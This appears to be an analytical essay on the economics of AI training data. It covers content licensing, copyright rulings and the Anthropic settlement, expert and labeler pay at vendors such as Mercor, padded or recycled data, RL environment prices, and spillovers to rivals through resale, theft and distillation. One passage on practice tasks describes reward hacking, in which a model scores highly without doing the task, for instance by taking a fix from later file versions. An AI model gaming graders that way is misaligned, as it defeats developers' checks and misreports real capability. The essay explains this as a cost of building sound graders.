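The AP's deal with Anthropic and Yahoo's collective license fit the view that payment for content used in answers is growing. But the evidence doesn't show that spending on training content has fallen, and Kelly himself doesn't think training is finished. It is safer to conclude that the total value of licensing deals overstates what developers pay for training data, since some of the money buys current news for answers.

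### The price of going without a license

A developer that can copy text from the web has little reason to pay for it unless copying is legally risky. Suppose a developer sees a 20 percent chance of losing a lawsuit and expects to owe $3,000 a book if it loses. A license would be worth up to $600 a book, plus the legal fees it saves, even if the book did not improve the model. License fees are therefore partly insurance. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha*, for instance, settled a lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company.

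In the United States, the risk depends mainly on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

One of the most important cases concerned data written specifically for training. ROSS Intelligence, a legal search company, commissioned about 25,000 memos to train its system. Each paired a legal question with several passages from court opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant." The contractors took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a federal appeals court ruled on September 29 that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not fair. ROSS wanted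 to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

The decision makes it easier to exclude rivals from using expert annotations, which gives companies more reason to pay for them. It is uncertain how far the decision applies to chatbots, because they generate new text, while ROSS's system only returned passages from existing court opinions. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that ROSS competed more directly with the headnotes' owner.

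The trial court had gone further, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), holding that harm to a "potential market for AI training data" was enough to weigh against ROSS. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because a copyright owner loses a license fee only if the developer needed a license. If other judges accept it, though, every deal a publisher signs will be evidence of a market and will strengthen the next publisher's claim.

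### What the Anthropic settlement bought

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

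The $3,000 compensates owners for piracy, although it resembles the price of a book license. On Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have avoided that part of the claim by obtaining the books legally. At an assumed $20 a copy, 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million, so the settlement cost more than 150 times as much as buying them. The settlement gives AI companies a strong reason to obtain books legally but a much weaker reason to pay for training rights.

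The court gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts the fees for the authors' lawyers at about $101.5 million, or roughly $210 a book. As of late November, the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the week of November 23 as the expected date for the first payments. These would cover about 70 percent of each award, with the rest due after Anthropic's last payment into the fund. Payments for books whose authors and publishers disagree about how to divide the money will come in a later round.

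In a larger case, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers now claim infringement of 10.8 million works. As of November 2, the judge had not ruled on fair use. At $3,000 a work, the total would exceed $32 billion, though a news article may be worth less than a book and the claims may fail. Even a small chance of losing that much could persuade a developer to sign licenses. A 1 percent chance would be an expected cost of $324 million, more than the $250 million reported for News Corp's five-year contract.

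OpenAI has published excerpts from 20 court filings that support its position, including one from the US government. It left out a filing by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation argues that training the models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. If the judge agreed, publishers would have a stronger claim to payment for answers than for training, and the deals would probably change accordingly.

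### The cost of writing it all again

Some researchers think developers owe writers far more than they pay. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate the replacement cost of training text, meaning what it would cost to pay people to write an equal amount from scratch. They assume that a writer produces 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost per word is

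$3.85 ÷ 1,800 ≈ $0.0021

and a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel applied this rate to the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They conclude that the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, well above the range they give. A more efficient training method would raise the ratio even if the data stayed the same, because training would cost less.

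The estimate of writing costs is deliberately low, because it assumes a rate of thirty words a minute, an ordinary typing speed that leaves no time for thought or research. It puts the cost of a 70,000-word novel at $150 and that of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at about $86,000, although the encyclopedia's fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. HarperCollins' price of $5,000 a title is more than 30 times the estimate for the novel. Even with such low estimates, data costs exceeded 10 percent of annual revenue at eight of the ten organizations that Kandpal and Raffel examined, and exceeded total revenue at three.

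These figures are evidence of how much labor went into the text. They don't establish an efficient price for using it, because another copy costs almost nothing. Suppose an article cost $200 to write and would be worth $1 to a developer. Both sides gain if the developer buys access for 50 cents. If the price is $200, the developer won't buy access and the writer gets nothing. Adding up replacement costs across developers would also count the same labor many times, since many models learn from the same web pages.

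Kandpal and Raffel focus mainly on what developers owe writers, and they acknowledge that the data could also be valued by its market value or expected benefits. One can believe that writers deserve a share of the profits without believing that each developer should pay the full cost of writing the text again. Replacement cost is more useful for estimating the cost of data that doesn't exist yet, because someone has to spend the hours producing it. Arrow's argument implies that a price near zero for existing text could still discourage future writing, but how creators respond is an empirical question.

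### Whether the fees pay for new work

Kelly calls license revenue "gravy, highly profitable." In his experience, selling magazine articles to databases was also close to pure profit because the articles already existed. If he is right, the publisher spends very little to earn the fee, and most of the payment is a transfer to the owner of old material.

A publisher could still use the profit to hire reporters. If Meta pays the maximum, News Corp's reported contracts with OpenAI and Meta are worth about $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. Ehsan gives News Corp's revenue for its latest quarter as $2.28 billion and its net income as $215 million. The fees would be about 1 percent of revenue but, before tax, equal to nearly 12 percent of net income. That is enough to pay for a good deal of journalism or to increase the return to shareholders. None of the reported terms require a publisher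 to spend the money on new or better-checked material.

The form of payment affects the incentive. A publisher that licenses its archive for a fixed fee receives the same amount whether or not it hires another fact-checker. A contract that includes future articles gives the publisher some reason to maintain its standards, because the buyer may not renew it. Payment by title can encourage new work more directly. A writer considering a specialized book could count on $2,500 from a license like Microsoft's, or $20,000 if eight developers licensed the book on the same terms. The incentive to write would then reflect the book's value to several users, as Samuelson's condition requires. However, the HarperCollins deal involved titles that were already in print.

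Paying by use also rewards new articles, but not necessarily accurate ones. According to the report that Deck quotes, a publisher might earn less when an AI product uses an article to check a fact than when one displays detailed election results and credits the source. Yet checking the fact may do more to prevent an error.

The AP is a more hopeful case, because licensing already provides most of its revenue and AI fees add to the income that pays for its reporting. But it would presumably have gathered election data for its other customers even without Anthropic's money, so the payment could have led to little additional work.

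Chegg, a homework help company, sells questions with answers written by experts, which are closer to curated training data. It earned $11 million from AI licensing in the first half of 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, but the buyers were licensing answers already in its library. Developers that need answers to new questions usually have to commission them.

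## What developers pay experts and labelers

Developers often commission new data through vendors, which recruit workers, organize projects and sell the results. The best-documented vendor is Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it to find professionals who could produce training data. Its contractors now include lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists, who write model answers, draft grading rubrics and judge chatbot output.

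### Where a dollar goes

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent of it, or $559 million, came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

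*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The summary wrongly describes the 70 percent as year-on-year growth, so its other figures deserve some caution, but the contractors' share and the margin are consistent with each other.

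In the spring of 2026, roughly 67 cents of each dollar that a developer paid Mercor went to the people who did the work. Mercor kept the other 33 cents, out of which it had to pay for staff, offices and software. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries.

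*The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a *New York Times* feature reprinted in The Star, provides a separate, rough check on these numbers. It reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. In June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day, and two-thirds of that is $3.7 million. A daily total of $4 million works out to about $133 per contractor, equivalent to about three hours' work at $45 an hour.

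Mercor expects its margin to reach 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. If contractor pay remains its main direct cost, contractors would receive about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue that year. Their share could fall without a cut in wages, because a vendor can pay for a task once and sell it to several customers. Mercor's website already lists "off-the-shelf data."

The figures for Mercor's rivals are rougher. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion and Surge AI's more recent revenue at close to $1 billion a year. But *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026), an investigation of the Chinese data industry, cites a *Forbes* report that Surge's revenue reached about $1.2 billion in 2024. Scale lost much of its business after Meta made a large investment in it, because other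 developers did not want Meta to learn what they were buying. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, entered the business in 2025 and has about 800 experts on its full-time staff. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026.

Investors may also be paying part of the cost. Mercor announced in November that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, and more than 35 smaller companies have started selling RL environments. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic encourages many vendors to compete partly because the vendors' investors can subsidize the price. If so, what developers pay understates the cost of making the data.

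### Lawyers at $400 an hour and students at 22 cents an item

Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. Typical earnings are probably lower, since these are advertised rates and often maximums.

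Z Finance, citing another Chinese outlet, describes an order at the other end of the market. A leading model developer in Beijing ordered 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming for 5 million yuan, or about $735,000. The contractor passed the work to a regional subcontractor, which passed it to campus agents and organizers of online groups. College students eventually wrote the answers.

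| Payment | Yuan per item | Share of the buyer's price |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to main contractor | 50 | 100% |
| Main contractor to regional subcontractor | 30 | 60% |
| Subcontractor to agents and organizers | 12–15 | 24–30% |
| Agents and organizers to students | 1.5–3 | 3–6% |

The developer paid more than $7 an item, and the student received 22 to 44 cents. If a careful answer on a point of law took ten minutes, the student would earn at most $2.65 an hour. Mercor's contractors receive more than ten times as large a share of the customer's price as the student did. One order can't establish what is typical in China, but it shows that a developer can pay a respectable price for expert work without any expert receiving that price.

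Skilled work can also be poorly paid, and a worker's location can affect pay as much as expertise does. *BanTMedQA* paid physicians in Bangladesh three to four dollars an hour, about 1 percent of the top rate for an American attorney. Companies that sell practice environments similarly hire overseas programmers to copy the websites of American businesses.

### Time limits and unpaid hours

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for an investigation published in Chinese translation as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Most asked him to use pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. The interviewees aren't a random sample, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But nearly all said that as a project went on, the requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank.

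One of them, Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. On her first Mercor project she wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, and she liked the job. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she had the same amount of time even though she also had to find questions the model could not answer.

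Another contractor, Chris, wrote for a television show until its producers began drafting episodes with ChatGPT. Mercor required him to run a program called Insightful, which timed his work to the second and monitored everything he did on his computer. He saw people disappear from projects after they mentioned that a task had taken too long. To look faster, he began reading instructions with the timer off. If he still reached the time limit, he turned the timer off and finished the task for free. Data companies say they use such software to record hours accurately and catch cheating.

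Unpaid time can greatly reduce a worker's effective hourly wage. A retail specialist told Dzieza that the time limit for each of her tasks fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If a task still took eight hours, a worker paid $45 an hour would earn $157.50 under the lowest limit, or less than $20 for each hour worked. The vendor's records would show three and a half hours at the full rate, so studies that calculate the cost of data from recorded hours may understate the labor involved.

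These workers are independent contractors, who generally lack the minimum wage and overtime protections that American law gives employees. Workers could cite controls such as close monitoring and strict time limits as evidence that a company had misclassified them as contractors.

Large customers can also end a project at short notice. In November 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that a project for Meta was ending because its scope had changed, Business Insider reported, citing an email to workers. Mercor soon offered them similar work, which contractors said paid less.

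### Buyer power and surplus workers

An employer has buyer power when its workers have few other places to sell their labor, so it can pay them less without losing them. Mercor's heavy dependence on a few developers is consistent with buyer power, as are its confidentiality rules. Projects have code names, managers refer only to "the client," and workers who discover the client's identity may not tell even their coworkers. This secrecy makes it harder for workers to compare offers.

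But a surplus of applicants would push pay down even if many employers were competing. In August 2025, Handshake found that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16 percent in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26 percent. Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, or over 160 for each of the 30,000 contractors it reportedly pays. On Katya's second project, managers would announce a batch of tasks half an hour ahead, and workers stopped whatever they were doing to claim tasks before they ran out.

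That scramble suggests a surplus of workers more than buyer power. An employer that uses its buyer power to hold down wages normally wants to hire more people at that wage but can't find them. Buyer power may still matter in narrow specialties or late in a project, when a worker has learned the client's rules and can't use that knowledge elsewhere.

The effect of a subsidy depends on the supply of skilled workers. If many qualified people want more work at current rates, a public funder could hire them without raising wages much. If skilled workers are scarce, some of the public money would raise the price that everyone pays for the same data.

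### Pay and the quality of labels

Higher pay can attract more capable people and give them a stronger reason to keep the job. It improves quality less if they still have too little time. When her limit reached three and a half hours, the retail specialist turned off Insightful and asked two chatbots how to change her question so that they would fail to answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written and make it sound more human.

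Every data company that Dzieza describes forbids workers from using chatbots to write their submissions, because customers are paying for verified human expertise. The harm depends on the product. A question that defeats the customer's model is useful even if a chatbot wrote it. A reference answer copied from a chatbot is much worse, since the customer's model will learn the chatbot's mistakes as though an expert had approved them.

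Z Finance offers some evidence that paying more for data work is worthwhile. An industry insider told it that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leads in video generation because its most capable people work on the data themselves. He thinks someone earning 100,000 yuan a month is far better at this work than someone earning 30,000. This is one person's opinion, and ability, experience and authority probably explain more of the difference than salary does.

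Comparing separate projects doesn't show whether higher pay produces better work. Shah and colleagues' clinicians earned the equivalent of $100 an hour, about four times as much as the ClinAlign physicians, but a smaller share of the clinicians' rubrics passed. These pass rates don't show that the lower-paid physicians did better work, because one project used a demanding scoring test and the other used a colleague's review. A fair test would randomly assign the same items to workers at different pay rates, give them the same time limit, and check their answers against an independent standard.

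Paying more people to look at each item is another way to buy quality. The three ClinAlign physicians all chose the same answer on 55.2 percent of questions. If each question has a right choice and each physician finds it independently with probability p, all three agree with probability

p³ + (1 − p)³ = 0.552

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A single physician would be right 82 percent of the time, a majority of three about 91 percent, and a majority of five about 95 percent. Tripling the labor for these choices would therefore halve the errors, but two more physicians would add only about four points. In practice the benefit is probably smaller, because physicians with similar training make similar mistakes and some questions may have no right choice.

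### Padded and recycled data

In the Chinese order, students earning at most 44 cents an item had little reason to follow the labeling manual. According to Z Finance, developers in China usually inspect only 3 to 5 percent of a delivery, so subcontractors prepare the first 5 percent carefully and generate the rest with scripts.

This trick works only if the inspector starts at the beginning. A random 3 percent sample of 100,000 items would contain 3,000 items, about 2,850 of them from the padded part, and even a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include some. Recognizing a fake answer in a specialized subject is harder and takes an expert's time, so random sampling won't help a buyer who can't tell a good item from a bad one.

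Some vendors also use many accounts to collect step-by-step reasoning from leading foreign models, reformat it and sell it as advanced reasoning data. Z Finance quotes Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher, as saying that apart from a few leading companies, small data startups sell almost entirely machine-generated data, perhaps after a person has glanced at it. Such data can still improve a weaker model, but a buyer who pays expert prices for it is overpaying, and a count of sales would overstate how much new work experts have done.

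A more direct defense is to test the data by training on it. In this test, called an ablation, the buyer trains two copies of a model identically, except that only one receives the vendor's data, and compares their scores. Chinese developers have begun running ablations vendor by vendor and permanently dropping suppliers whose data brings no improvement. The threat of being dropped restores some of the advantage that careful vendors lose when buyers can't judge quality by inspection.

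The results can mislead. Buyers often run the test on a very small model, and Z Finance reports that the same batch can seem useful at one company and useless at another, perhaps because the companies already own different data or perhaps because of noise. Vendors can also influence the test. Some publish a difficult benchmark on which most models score poorly, then sell training data drawn from the same source. A model trained on that data will score higher on the benchmark without necessarily improving at anything else, so the buyer needs test questions the vendor has never seen.

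Even a good test may not decide who gets the contract. Industry insiders told Z Finance that a vendor's real advantage is often its connections with the people who control data budgets, and that some vendors have secretly promised those people shares in the company.

### The price of a practice task

RL environments are among the most expensive data that developers buy. The prices below come mainly from Barber and Denain's interviews, but the two Chinese figures come from Z Finance.

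| Product | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website for a model to practice on | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely |
| One record of real user behavior, China | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($147–$441) |
| One record of complex work across several programs, China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,470) |

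A copied website can support hundreds of tasks, which lowers the cost per task. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such sites and can reuse them for later models. Three hundred sites at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, very little for a company of its size. Contracts for environments and tasks are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

Much of what developers pay for a task goes toward checking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task asks. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the fix in a later version of the program's files. Builders have to revise a grader many times to close such loopholes.

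Builders also have to get the difficulty right. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2 or 3 percent of its attempts. At a success rate of 2 percent, there is a 27 percent chance that 64 attempts will all fail, in which case the model learns nothing from them. If a model never succeeds, the builder may need another expert to solve the task without help, to show that it is possible. Once a model succeeds about 70 percent of the time, the developer might discard the task, so tasks can become obsolete as models improve.

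One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and controlling quality are hard. Another said the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required standard. If they are right, a public funder that doubled its budget for experts would not quickly get twice as many good tasks, even if plenty of experts applied.

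Developers can get coding tasks more cheaply by automatically extracting them from public software, where programmers have already done much of the expensive work by writing the repairs. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software on GitHub. A program checked that at least one test failed before each repair and that the failing tests passed after it. Less than 5 percent of the candidates, or 21,336 tasks, passed all the filters. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks also extracted from GitHub. Commissioning that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

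### Whether expensive chips justify expensive tasks

Mechanize, a startup that builds software engineering tasks for AI developers, has argued that developers should pay much more for each task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) bases this argument on the cost of the computing power that a task uses during training.

They expected a typical attempt at a task to produce about 500,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, within a year. They valued a million tokens at $15, the price that outside customers then paid for output from the model Grok 4. If the model makes 64 attempts, one training run costs

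500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

per task. A developer that uses the task in five runs spends $2,400 on computing. At the 100,000 tokens that were typical when they wrote, the total was $480, which is roughly where their estimate of the right price at the time, about $500 a task, comes from. Saving money on the task itself would, they argue, be like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari.

Computing costs make the difference in price between tasks matter less. Suppose a developer can choose between a $200 task and a $2,000 task. On purchase price alone, the model has to learn ten times as much from the expensive task for it to be worth buying. If each task also requires $2,400 of computing, the totals are $2,600 and $4,400, so the model has to learn only 69 percent more. It might not learn that much more, because a higher price doesn't reliably buy a better task.

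The result also depends on how computing is valued. Using the customer price makes sense if the developer could have sold all that computing power instead. If it has spare chips, or would have to cut its prices to sell more, the real cost is lower. In July 2026, analysts on SemiAnalysis's podcast estimated Anthropic's margin on such sales at 85 percent or more, according to 许's Chinese transcript in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. At that margin, computing with a customer price of $2,400 would cost $360 or less to supply. The expensive task would then have to teach the model more than four times as much as the cheap one.

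Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon spend a few thousand dollars on each task for their flagship models. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it had an interest in persuading them. Prices at the top of the market have moved in that direction, and the SemiAnalysis analysts said that developers would pay more than $10,000 for the best coding tasks. Those prices are weak evidence about the average, however, and the usual range given by Barber and Denain ends at $2,000.

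### Data budgets and computing budgets

The same analysts expected leading developers to budget well over $10 billion for RL data in 2026. That figure is hard to reconcile with vendors' known revenue. If Sacra's estimate is right, Mercor's revenue for the year will be about $2 billion, and not all of that comes from RL data. The rest of the budget would have to go to other vendors or in-house work, or go unspent. Z Finance puts the comparable budget in China at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million.

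Computing costs are better documented, at least for Anthropic, which published a prospectus before its stock market listing (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Computing is the company's largest operating expense and cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total for the first half of the year but no separate figure for data.

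Anthropic's other figures put an upper limit of about $8 billion on any data costs recorded outside computing. In those six months, it had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were $16.979 billion. Computing and infrastructure accounted for all but about $8 billion of that, and the remainder also included salaries, marketing and legal fees.

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion a year on RL environments. That would be $500 million per half-year, less than 6 percent of its computing bill. Erdil and colleagues' figures imply a much higher ratio, with a task priced at $200 to $2,000 costing between 8 and 83 percent as much as the computing it uses. The two ratios measure different things, because Anthropic's bill includes computing for pretraining and for answering customers' questions, neither of which uses RL tasks.

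Spending on vendors also doesn't include the cost of data that developers make themselves. OpenAI is building its own team of human data workers to avoid paying vendors' margins, and xAI has employed "AI tutors" since it launched. Z Finance cites a report that about nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek work on data in some form. If so, much of DeepSeek's spending on data goes to salaries.

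## How far the benefits reach rival developers

In the eight-firm example, data is either completely secret or open to everyone. Most real data is somewhere in between, because rivals may obtain the data itself, the skill a model learned from it, or the know-how used to make it.

How much rivals benefit matters for any subsidy. Suppose one of the eight firms pays for a dataset, and each of its seven rivals gets 5 percent as much benefit from every extra item as the payer does. Taking that percentage as given, the efficient dataset is (1 + 7 × 0.05)^(2/3) ≈ 1.2 times as large as the one the payer would buy for itself. If each rival gets 60 percent as much, it is three times as large.

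### Vendors that serve competitors

Competitors often share a supplier because four American vendors hold more than 75 percent of the market, according to an industry count cited in Dagher's *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026). Mercor serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as two younger American developers, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to 茄子. AfterQuery, a San Francisco startup founded in 2025, supplied data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. It also works with Thinking Machines Lab and some Chinese developers, according to 智东西's *两个00后给英伟达供数据，估值215亿* (2026).

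Sharing a vendor does not by itself create a spillover. If Alibaba hires Mercor's experts to write new tasks, Alibaba pays for its own data and gains nothing from what OpenAI spent. The extra demand may hurt OpenAI slightly by raising experts' wages. When a vendor resells an existing task, the same labor serves several models, but the later buyers still pay. The first buyer probably paid less because it let the vendor keep resale rights.

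The four- to fivefold premium for exclusive deals suggests that vendors expect at most about five customers for a typical task. A vendor that expects to sell a task to five developers loses five ordinary sales by making it exclusive, so it should ask at least five times the ordinary price. The number of expected customers may be lower, because some buyers pay extra just to keep a task from competitors.

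Know-how is harder to charge for. Dagher describes developers running experiments, finding what their models still can't do, and returning to the vendor for new tasks and better graders. The vendor learns from each round, so its next customer avoids mistakes that an earlier one paid to correct. Exclusive rights to the tasks would do little to prevent this. But the earlier customer benefits too if the vendor also learned from other developers' projects.

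### American vendors and Chinese developers

In August 2026, *Forbes* reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. On November 11, the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and AfterQuery, in connection with work for Chinese developers. It reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which summarizes both investigations, notes that the evidence varied from vendor to vendor and that the $500 million covers all kinds of labeling, not only RL environments.

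The $500 million estimate is shaky because *Forbes* got it from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive puts Chinese customers at less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, which is under $30 million a year at its latest estimated revenue. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, cites a *New York Post* report that one American vendor earned only about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue in China. If the total is right, some other vendors must depend on China much more heavily.

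The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the Chinese report that put the country's entire RL data budget at no more than $300 million. Both can be right only if Chinese developers spend at least $200 million a year with American vendors on other kinds of data.

As EconoTimes summarizes them, neither investigation separates resold data from custom work. ChinaTalk said vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and *Forbes* described standardized datasets that vendors can sell to several buyers. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk calls resold datasets these vendors' most profitable product, which is plausible because a second sale requires almost no labor. If the whole $500 million bought non-exclusive data, the same data would have cost $2 billion to $2.5 billion on exclusive terms. If it all bought custom work, rival developers would gain only know-how.

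Mercor reported that it trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists, and that the model's success rate on a separate 480-task test rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 a task, a similar set would cost between $386,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor had an interest in a good result, and its account of the training does not mention a sale to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major role in improving models from Moonshot and Z.ai, two other Chinese developers, but a belief about private sales is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

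Chinese developers also produce much of their own data. bayesiansapien (2026), summarizing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's visits to Chinese labs, reports that the labs prefer to build RL data rather than buy it and have a low opinion of the data industry's quality.

Dagher wants the US government to ban sales of custom training data to listed Chinese developers, and Congressman Michael McCaul has warned vendors to stop working for China if they want government contracts. These developers pay for the data, so a ban would not stop free-riding, whatever its merits for security. It would leave vendors with fewer buyers to share the cost of reusable tasks. China may also impose limits. Dagher cites reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data abroad.

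### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A vendor also knows what data its customers request, which may reveal where their models are weak and what they plan to train next. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Buteau concludes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that neutrality is now part of what vendors sell.

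The risk that Meta would see their data made Scale less valuable to customers and gave them reason to leave, even if Meta never saw it. Hovde (2025) warns in *AI Data Annotation Risks* of a similar danger from foreign investment in American data companies.

A developer can avoid the risk of a leak by making its data in-house, and Barber and Denain list confidentiality among the reasons for doing so. But then it can't share the cost of reusable tasks with other buyers, so fear of a leak can lead developers to wastefully duplicate each other's work even if nothing leaks.

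### The Mercor breach

Theft could give rivals the data itself, with no payment to the developer or vendor. On March 30, 2026, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the data allegedly included candidate profiles, video interviews and source code, and that the asking price was $1 million for non-exclusive use. Mercor was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the price equaled about 16 hours of their pay.

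It is unclear how much training data the hackers took, if any. We can't infer much from the size of the theft, because video takes up far more space than text. A thousand hours of interviews could fill a terabyte, while 100,000 answers of 500 words each would take less than a gigabyte. A buyer would also face the problem Arrow described, with even less reason than usual to trust the seller, and could end up in court for using the files.

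Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, reportedly because the breach might have exposed secrets about how developers build their models. The work had not resumed by July, according to 茄子. Kannegieter asks why anyone would invest in custom datasets if hackers let others use them for free. So far, developers have not stopped investing, and Mercor's annual revenue rate roughly doubled between the breach and June. However, one breach with unknown contents is a weak test of his argument, and repeated thefts of finished datasets could have a larger effect.

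### Staff moves

Employees who change jobs take know-how with them, including which graders a model learned to exploit and which datasets were useless. In February 2026, Mercor's recruiters were offering employees of its rival micro1 cash signing bonuses on top of generous pay, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). Chinese developers also recruit from one another, and The Information has reported that Tencent poached researchers from ByteDance.

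Knowledge gained from a company's experiments can reach a rival as soon as an employee who has it starts work there. The rival pays for it through the employee's salary and bonus, but the company that paid for the experiments receives nothing. Confidentiality agreements can forbid people to take files or reveal specific secrets, but an experienced researcher will still remember that a certain approach failed.

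### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distill their own models. When a competitor distills a developer's model, the student can pick up some of the skill the teacher gained from expensive data, even though the competitor never sees that data.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek had distilled its models without permission, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). OpenAI's memo, which the Alliance for American Manufacturing quotes, describes DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI." Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax about two weeks later.

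In September, three US agencies said that six Chinese companies might have evaded usage restrictions and collected large numbers of answers from American models through millions of requests. China's foreign ministry denied it. The agencies did not release complete records, so outsiders can't easily check the claim, as Easy Mandarin News' *U.S. Says Six Chinese AI Companies Learned Extensively from U.S. Models* (2026) notes. In July, China's commerce ministry had already accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

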